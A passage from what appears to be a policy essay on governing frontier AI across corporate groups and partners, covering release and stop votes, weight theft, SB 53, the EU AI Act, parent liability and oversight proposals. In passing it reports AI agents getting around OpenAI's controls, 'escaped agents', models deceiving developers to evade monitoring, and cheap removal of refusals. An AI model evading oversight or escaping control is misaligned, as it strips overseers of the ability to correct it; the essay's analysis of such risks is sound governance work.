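Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. The simplest way is to share evidence, though agents may still disagree. Agents who can't talk to each other can each require a larger benefit before acting, and this threshold should rise with the number of agents. The group could also let one agent decide for everyone or hold a majority vote. In the simulations, a majority vote did almost as well as perfectly informed agents would.

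However, a vote among the companies that hold the weights could be biased towards release. Bostrom and colleagues warn that agents who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A cloud company that considered a model too dangerous to host, for example, would have no copy and so no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether an agent that intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote.

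The main objection is that, historically, lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably would not have. They admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have balanced the curse.

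Ellsberg's case is a good argument for protecting people who disclose a danger, but a weaker one for letting any one company release a model without the others' agreement, because the release can create a danger that the others can't undo. A developer can require agreement before a release without requiring it before an employee reports a problem.

### Why stopping may need a different rule

A veto has the same problem in reverse. When every reviewer has to agree, the most pessimistic one decides, so good projects can be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some of those vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, but others presumably serve national interests.

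Companies can abuse vetoes too. Suppose one of two reviewers is a competitor that protects its own products by blocking a fifth of the safe models it would otherwise approve. The share of safe models released would fall from 81% to 65%. Microsoft and Google both host rivals' models, so they would face this temptation. The developer could require a written safety reason for every refusal, but a competitor with good engineers could probably find one.

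A model that is already running keeps running while its reviewers disagree, as in a deadlocked joint venture. With the error rates used above, if either of two reviewers can stop a running model, they stop 96% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones. If both must agree, they stop 64% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones.

Letting either reviewer stop the model is usually better when a mistaken stop interrupts service for a few hours and a missed danger could kill people. A mistaken stop is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. The case for a single veto is weaker if a hospital depends on the model, or if five companies can each stop it, since together they would stop 41% of safe models.

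Restarting a stopped model means approving it again, so it should need the same agreement among reviewers as a release. Otherwise, any reviewer who disagreed with a stop could reverse it alone. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a wasteful tug-of-war when agents can undo one another's actions.

Stopping also takes more communication than approving. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a unit with a veto must tell the others what it has rejected, while a unit that can approve projects alone need not. A host that switches off its own copy because of a dangerous flaw therefore has to tell the other hosts.

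### The right to decide and the power to decide

Counting votes reveals little about who controls a decision if some voters don't know enough to judge it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does, she will often approve whatever he proposes.

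In their model, a superior has formal authority over every decision, and she and her subordinate each investigate possible projects. Suppose she learns enough to choose for herself 20% of the time and he learns enough 90% of the time. She then makes the decision in 20% of cases. In another 72% she approves his proposal without being able to judge it, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to propose anything.

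This applies most obviously to part-time directors, such as the members of OpenAI's SSC, who depend on reports from management. Real authority shifts towards the subordinate when a decision is urgent, when the superior is overloaded, or when several superiors must agree before they intervene. The last of these is another reason not to require unanimity for an emergency stop. Real authority without formal authority is insecure, as DeepMind's founders found when Google ended the talks on independence.

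Aghion and Tirole also consider superiors who let a project start and then decide whether to stop it. If stopping is expensive, they will stop the project only when the harm from continuing exceeds the expense. A committee that reviews a model after release will therefore accept some problems it would have rejected before release, even if its members haven't changed their minds about the risk.

The result depends on the assumptions that the two people can't describe the projects in a contract beforehand, that the subordinate doesn't respond to financial rewards, and that their interests overlap enough that the superior would rather approve his proposal than do nothing. The last assumption is doubtful for a dangerous model. If a bad release could be catastrophic, a committee that can't judge the evidence should refuse until it can. Aghion and Tirole allow for this, noting that a superior who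 fears a harmful project can use her formal authority to make the subordinate rule it out. Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had delayed some models by asking for more information, which is a use of formal authority to gain real authority.

More supervision also has a drawback, because in the model a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into his own investigation. Safety staff might do the same if a distant committee routinely ignored their recommendations.

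### Does coordination require a central decision?

Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein (2008) show in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that giving headquarters the final say isn't always right, even when several offices have to act together. They consider a company whose divisions must adapt to local conditions but also coordinate with each other. Each manager knows the local conditions, favours their own division, and can send messages that nobody can verify. The company can't use bonuses or detailed contracts to improve the messages, so it can only choose who decides.

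As coordination becomes more important, managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Managers who decide for themselves need accurate information about one another's plans. If headquarters decides, each manager has a reason to exaggerate so that the common decision suits their own division. Letting managers decide can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important.

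Matouschek and colleagues find that managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can end up better informed about local conditions than any of them. But letting one division decide for all is best when that division has more private information than the others, managers are not too biased towards their own divisions, and the need for coordination is large.

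A developer's network only partly fits these assumptions. An office in Singapore may know best which local language defeats a misuse filter, and it could reasonably choose its own settings. But handing over the weights affects everyone, and one office can't adapt that decision to local conditions without exposing the others. Safety evidence is also easier to verify than a manager's claim about local demand, at least when the office sends its test records along with its summary. The argument against central decisions is weaker when headquarters can check those records.

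### Theft bypasses the vote

A thief who steals the weights doesn't need anyone's approval. If five sites each have an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.6%. To bring the combined risk down to 2%, each site would have to cut its own risk to about 0.4%.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from those whose reliability depends on the smallest effort. Reliability benefits everyone, so each participant is tempted to leave the work to others. A host that protects the weights pays the full cost of its guards and software, but the developer and the public would bear much of the loss from a theft. The host may therefore spend too little even if it calculates its own interests correctly.

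The 9.6% figure assumes that the risks at the five sites are independent. A determined thief who can try each site in turn might have a higher chance of success. But if one flaw in shared software would expose all five sites and there were no other way in, the chance of losing at least one copy would be 2%, the same as for a single site. Shared weaknesses therefore don't always make a theft more likely, whereas a shared blind spot among reviewers makes their unanimous approval much less reliable.

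## What does the law require of corporate groups and their partners?

The new AI laws mostly put duties on the company that trained or released the model. A sister company, cloud host or licensee usually has duties only if it also fits the legal definition of a developer or provider, though a law could make cloud hosts spend more on protecting a model's weights.

### Which companies does California's law cover?

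California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines affiliates by control. If a research lab earns $50 million, its parent $200 million and a sister company $300 million, the group's total is $550 million and the lab is a large frontier developer. A cloud host's revenue would not count if the host had only a contract with the lab or a small stake in it. The Act doesn't define control, so a half-owned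 joint venture is harder to classify.

Apart from its definition, the word "affiliate" appears only in this revenue test. A sister company's revenue can therefore add to the lab's duties without creating any for the sister company.

The Act does not add up affiliates' computing power in the same way. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. The finished model is over the threshold, but a frontier developer must be a person who used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither subsidiary did. The attorney general could argue that the parent directed both and so trained the model itself. That argument might well succeed, since courts must interpret the Act liberally, but the drafters could have made it unnecessary by counting affiliates' computing power too.

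### What a covered developer has to do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework has to describe:

- the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it
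- how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- how it stops insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased weights
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

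California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company chooses most of the rules in it. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify" because developers have much of the expertise and the state can check their claims (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models cause, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so victims have to rely on other laws.

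Under the Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, but the Act doesn't specify whether another company in the same group is a third party. If SpaceX counted as a third party, xAI would have to publish a report on any new model it gave SpaceX's engineers. If SpaceX didn't count as one, the engineers' access would be internal use, and only the state would receive the risk summary. Giving a contractor a model mainly for the contractor to evaluate is not deployment.

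### Which incidents California wants to hear about

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
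2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This list leaves out some serious events. For example, the first category would not apply if a thief had copied a model's weights but not yet hurt anyone, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

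The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified either. No one is known to have been hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on the fourth category. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but that is not necessarily the same as deceiving the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

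Even when SB 53's reporting duty applies, the developer has to tell the government, not the victim or the other companies running the model. A contractor or host has no duty to report unless it is itself a frontier developer, although anyone may send the state a report. SB 53 would therefore not have required Irregular to warn its other customers, or OpenAI to warn Australia.

Employees can sometimes fill this gap. A frontier developer may not punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A large frontier developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and share their reports with its directors every quarter, except with a director accused in the report. These protections seem to cover only the developer's own employees, so an engineer at a testing contractor or sister company would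 probably have to rely on another law.

California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The law therefore offers little extra protection in the case of a model like Claude Gov, which the developer can't monitor.

### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A developer with one national reporting procedure will therefore have to meet New York's deadline.

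| Law | Who has the main duties | Do affiliates count together? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company that trained the model | For revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The company that trained the model | For revenue | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | There is no revenue test | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days | Duties: August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: August 2026 |

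Illinois has a similar framework, SB 315. According to Ziosi, California's SB 53 inspired both it and New York's framework. Definitions and deadlines may still differ between the Illinois and California frameworks, so a developer can't assume that complying with SB 53 is enough in Illinois.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules that the states had tried first. A corporate group would then have one set of American deadlines. But if Congress copied California's definitions unchanged, the federal rules would have the same gaps.

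### Who is the provider in Europe?

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is higher (DLA Piper, 2025), so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be over the European threshold but well below California's.

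The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this definition to several common arrangements. A company that pays another to build a model and then releases it is the provider. Uploading a model to a site like Hugging Face does not make the site the provider. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the work, but it can be the consortium itself, so the partners should agree on who the provider is before release.

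A developer can also avoid the provider role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A reseller that ignored the exclusion could take on duties it lacks the staff and test records to fulfil.

A subsidiary that has a model developed and releases it under its own name can be the provider, even if its parent did all the training in another country. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with California's law (OpenAI). Naming a provider does not settle the question, because the Commission can examine who actually placed a model on the market.

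The size of a fine could depend on which company in the group is the provider. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a subsidiary is the provider, its lawyers might argue that only its own turnover counts. European competition authorities usually count the whole group's turnover, but the AI Act's provision on model providers doesn't specify whether the Commission should do the same.

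### When a partner modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. Under the guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to build the original. Cursor would therefore probably have become a provider if it had built Composer 2 with more than a third of the computing power used for Kimi K2.5 and had released the new model in the EU under its own name.

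Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25. For any other model, it is a third of 10^23, the guidelines' rough minimum for a general-purpose model. A modifier that meets the test for a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for its own version.

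The test is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to change a model rather than how dangerous the changed model is. Removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a partner could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. The original provider would then have the legal duties for a model whose safeguards the partner had removed. A lower limit would catch more of these changes, but it would impose duties on thousands of companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

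### What Europe's code says about responsibility inside a company

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter asks a provider to assign four responsibilities.

1. Oversight: a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
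2. Ownership: senior executives manage the risks and respond to incidents.
3. Support and monitoring: an executive who does not also run a core business, such as a chief risk officer, checks the work of those who own the risks.
4. Assurance: an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the whole system works, with outside help where appropriate.

This separates the people who want to release a model from those who check it. The company must also give all four groups enough money, staff, computing power and information. The chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models, though smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

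The code doesn't explain how to divide this work among companies in a group. At OpenAI, the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, alongside the SSC. The Irish directors need test results from San Francisco to do this properly. They could in principle refuse to release a model in Europe, but the framework gives them "oversight" without an express right of approval, and the parent company can replace them.

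### Two rulebooks at OpenAI

OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the older policy the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. California's penalty for breaking a framework probably applies only to the newer document, which is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. The table compares the two texts.

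| | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
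| Internal use | Covered "in some cases" | Covers significant internal agents, and any model that reaches Critical |
| The most dangerous models | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "may" consult them | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
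| Companies it makes responsible | OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited | None; it assigns roles to executives and directors |

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. That is true of the most important rule, because only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. But the new framework covers smaller disasters and two more risks. The two also differ less on outside experts than the coalition suggests, since the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI decide when a release warrants their help. And only the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more cautious than the competitor.

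OpenAI's rule on internal use may not satisfy SB 53. The statute requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's text applies its processes to internal use only in some cases, and mentions only that one risk. A regulator could reasonably ask about other risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to help design a weapon. OpenAI has since gone further in practice and, according to its November post, now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

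OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company under financial pressure would be tempted to cut that expense, and could do so more easily if its legally binding framework didn't require the monitoring.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new framework has risk tiers numbered one to three, but that the company published no tier for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra and instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

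The missing tier label for cyberattacks matters little because readers can infer it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the older framework, which defines that level in almost the same words as the new framework's Tier 3. The omission is also not necessarily a breach, since the new framework's commitment to tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for manipulation.

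Loss of control is a more serious problem. The new framework states that OpenAI currently estimates this risk, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of such assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess the model, it may not have followed its own framework. The Preparedness Framework partly covers this risk, because it tracks self-improvement and requires safeguards against dangerous models that might act against their developer's wishes. OpenAI could argue that its reports on those safeguards are enough, although a reader would have to piece the assessment together from them.

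The older Preparedness Framework still matters legally. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over that statement even if the framework isn't binding.

### Does supervising a subsidiary make the parent liable?

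A company's shareholders normally risk only the money they have invested. This rule, called limited liability, applies to a parent company much as it does to somebody who owns a few shares. If a subsidiary with $100 million causes $1 billion of damage, its victims can take the $100 million and any insurance, but usually can't make the parent pay the rest.

However, a parent can be liable for its own carelessness. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a local mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, claiming that a copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty of care depended on how far it had taken over, controlled, supervised or advised on the mine's management. Vedanta had published material claiming responsibility for environmental standards across its group, and the court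 thought this, together with evidence of what Vedanta actually did, arguably created a duty.

*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills in Nigeria. The lower court had treated group-wide policies as weak evidence of a duty, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that a parent might owe a duty if it managed the activity jointly with its subsidiary, issued faulty safety policies, took steps to make the subsidiary follow them, or publicly claimed to supervise the subsidiary, even if it did not actually do so.

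In both cases, the court decided only that the villagers had an arguable case that could go to trial, not that the parent was liable. An AI developer could face a similar claim if, for example, its headquarters chose the misuse filters for a subsidiary and the filters failed. American courts may be more protective of parents. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court distinguished a parent that runs the polluting activity from one that only sets general policies and monitors the budget.

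These rules could discourage a parent from supervising its subsidiary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsupervised subsidiary has a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the parent would lose only the $100 million it has invested. Suppose also that close supervision cuts the chance to 1% but makes the parent liable for all the damage. Supervision then reduces the expected damage from $40 million to $10 million, but raises the parent's expected loss from $4 million to $10 million, plus the cost of supervision.

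This problem is real but usually less severe than in the example. Supervising a subsidiary doesn't make a parent liable for every accident, since victims still have to prove that the parent was careless. A disaster could also destroy the whole group's reputation, whoever is legally responsible. Doing nothing carries some risk too for a developer that has publicly promised to supervise its models everywhere. Still, a parent's lawyers may prefer vague guidance to firm instructions. A law that required parents to supervise dangerous subsidiaries would remove much of the advantage of staying uninvolved.

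### What competitors may tell one another

Competition law is more lenient toward companies in the same group than toward partners. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't illegally conspire with each other, because they are one business. European law has a similar rule. Google can therefore freely discuss a delayed release with DeepMind, but it must be more careful with Anthropic, which is a competitor as well as a cloud customer.

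Competitors can generally exchange technical facts about a danger. American competition authorities said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that a particular prompt defeats a model's refusals seems much the same. Prices, customers' names and release plans are riskier to share, because competitors could use them to avoid competing. A full incident report may contain both kinds of information, so the companies would need to separate the two before sharing it.

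An agreement between competitors to delay their models is even riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this safety argument because it would not accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers could try to argue that a short delay to fix a specific flaw in all their models is different. An open-ended agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend unless a government authorised it.

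A developer can still delay its own model. A cloud host and a developer may also have a good reason to discuss a release date, since the host needs to have the computers ready. But if the host sells a competing model, it should keep that date from the people who plan its own releases. Uncertainty about the rules can discourage useful warnings, because a cautious lawyer may advise saying nothing.

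### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should select companies for regulation by a measure such as their annual spending on AI research, rather than select models by the computing power used to train them. The rules would then cover the company's whole conduct, as banking regulation covers a bank and not just each loan.

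The case for regulating companies based on their total spending is strong for dangers that arise before release. A company can have poor security or use a dangerous model internally without releasing anything. Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated as developers get more capability from less training. A company's total spending is harder to disguise, and the few companies that spend the most are likely to build the most capable models.

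One objection to entity-based rules is that they would miss a small company that builds or modifies a dangerous model, although they could leave existing rules for particular uses in place. Another is that a group could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold, so the law would have to count affiliates' spending together. That still wouldn't reach a licensee or an independent cloud host. A threshold would also cover large companies whose AI work poses little danger, and regulators might find it difficult to judge a company's overall conduct. *Trust but Verify* lists Ball as a contributor from OpenAI, which he joined after he and Ramakrishnan published the proposal.

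SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since it selects models by computing power and then places most duties on developers in groups with high revenue. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can check which companies are covered, and it could also recommend counting affiliates' computing power. A combination makes more sense for corporate networks than either test alone, because a company-wide rule can cover security and internal use, while a rule for particular models can still apply when a small partner holds the weights.

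### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its governance and its use of outside evaluators, but it does not require an external auditor or a board committee. The accord could therefore have the most effect at Meta and xAI, which scored 10% or less for a board risk committee in SaferAI's study. A committee of xAI's own board would have much less authority than one at its parent, SpaceX.

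The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure but no penalty under the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' models, were not among the six signatories.

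## What arrangement would keep decisions consistent?

Six developers have promised the White House that they will have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A developer could have all three and still not know who should act when a partner's copy of a model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers and the developers have made more detailed proposals, but most deal with decisions inside one company. Drug companies have more experience sharing safety decisions with partners.

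### Three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a scheme that most listed companies already use. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and manage its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, which advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

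An internal auditor checks the risk officer's work as well as the engineers'. Suppose a risk officer tells the directors that all five companies running a model have installed a new misuse filter. The auditor might find that the officer counted the companies that had received the filter rather than those that had switched it on. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that part-time directors need this second source of information.

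The scheme would help most with risks that two teams each assume the other is handling. Apparently nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had the job of comparing the test instructions with the network settings, and an auditor who asked who was responsible for this might have exposed the gap. But an auditor has authority only inside the corporate group, so to inspect a cloud host, the developer needs an audit clause in its contract with the host.

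There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. He cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That is mildly encouraging for corporate groups, but the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions. Banks have widely adopted the scheme and still have scandals, though some banks may have set it up badly.

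Schuett suggests that a smaller laboratory could start by giving one person the third-line job, so the direct cost can be low. Critics object that extra layers slow decisions, that auditors sometimes side with the managers they check, and that staff in each line may be less careful because the other lines exist.

Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also 0%. Some have probably appointed auditors since then, because signatories to Europe's code are expected to have an internal auditor or someone similar.

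### A named person and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by having a developer publish who can stop a model, a step it can take alone. They want the disclosure to include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A developer that has never stopped anything should say so.

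They also want every important decision recorded in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse it and, later, what happened. The OpenAI team that handled the July crash might have learned of the 27 June warning from such a record.

In a network, each company would need its own named person. Night-shift staff at a cloud host can do little with the name of someone at headquarters unless they also have a phone number and a contract that requires them to follow that person's orders.

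The paper's more ambitious proposal is to put an independent team of supervisors inside each developer. The team would have an employee's access and the power to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' wages, so none could stop the pay of supervisors it disliked. The team would take a concern first to a senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

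Rosenbacke and colleagues support this mostly with analogies. They list fifty older checks, from football referees to quarantine, but accept that these only illustrate the idea and don't show it would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. One of their own examples is a failure, in which Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

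Naming people may also lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend, because they expect personal blame. A safety chief could avoid blame by rejecting every difficult model, much as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes to reduce this problem by judging a decision on the evidence available at the time. It also acknowledges a different weakness in a contract that lets a supervisor stop a developer. The developer could withdraw from the contract, or move the work to another country, just when a stop would do it the most harm.

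People who object need protection too, and the paper proposes keeping their names confidential. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but employees may become more cautious either way.

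No developer appears to have published all four parts of this arrangement. OpenAI comes closest, with its Control Room and its September halt, but it has not publicly named the person who has the authority to order a stop.

### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, have a history in safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI wants these documents to develop into full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse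 than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. They would include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

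The automatic pause is especially useful because it works even when no one is awake. The vetoes are stricter than OpenAI's written procedure for releases, in which the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendation. But the reviewers all work for one company and read the same document, so they could easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI has put at least part of this into practice. In November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the related security work had also brought significant costs and delays to research. A developer that takes on such costs and delays alone may fall behind its competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI made this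 argument on 30 November, when it called for industry-wide limits and cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause.

A larger gap for a corporate network is that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. An earlier proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), leaves out the downstream companies that build products on frontier models. Under these proposals, a partner could therefore fine-tune a model after the developer had finished its safety case, without anyone having to write a new one. The developer could close this gap by making a new safety case a condition of the partner's licence.

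### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with its first four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice, and it will publish two reports. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reported.

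Apollo has some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

The evaluators have less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards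 for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Access to Slack could matter a great deal because staff often mention an odd result to a colleague long before anyone writes a report. OpenAI's first sightings of its escaped agents in May never reached the leaders who needed to know about them. OpenAI would presumably object that the same messages contain trade secrets and details of employees' private lives.

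OpenAI has therefore carried out part of its promise. Two months after the pledge, WXPR reported only that Anthropic had said it would set up its programme. OpenAI's published terms let evaluators look and report, but not stop a run. The terms also concern OpenAI's own models and systems, so an evaluator would probably not see what a partner had done to its copy of a model.

### How drug companies share safety decisions

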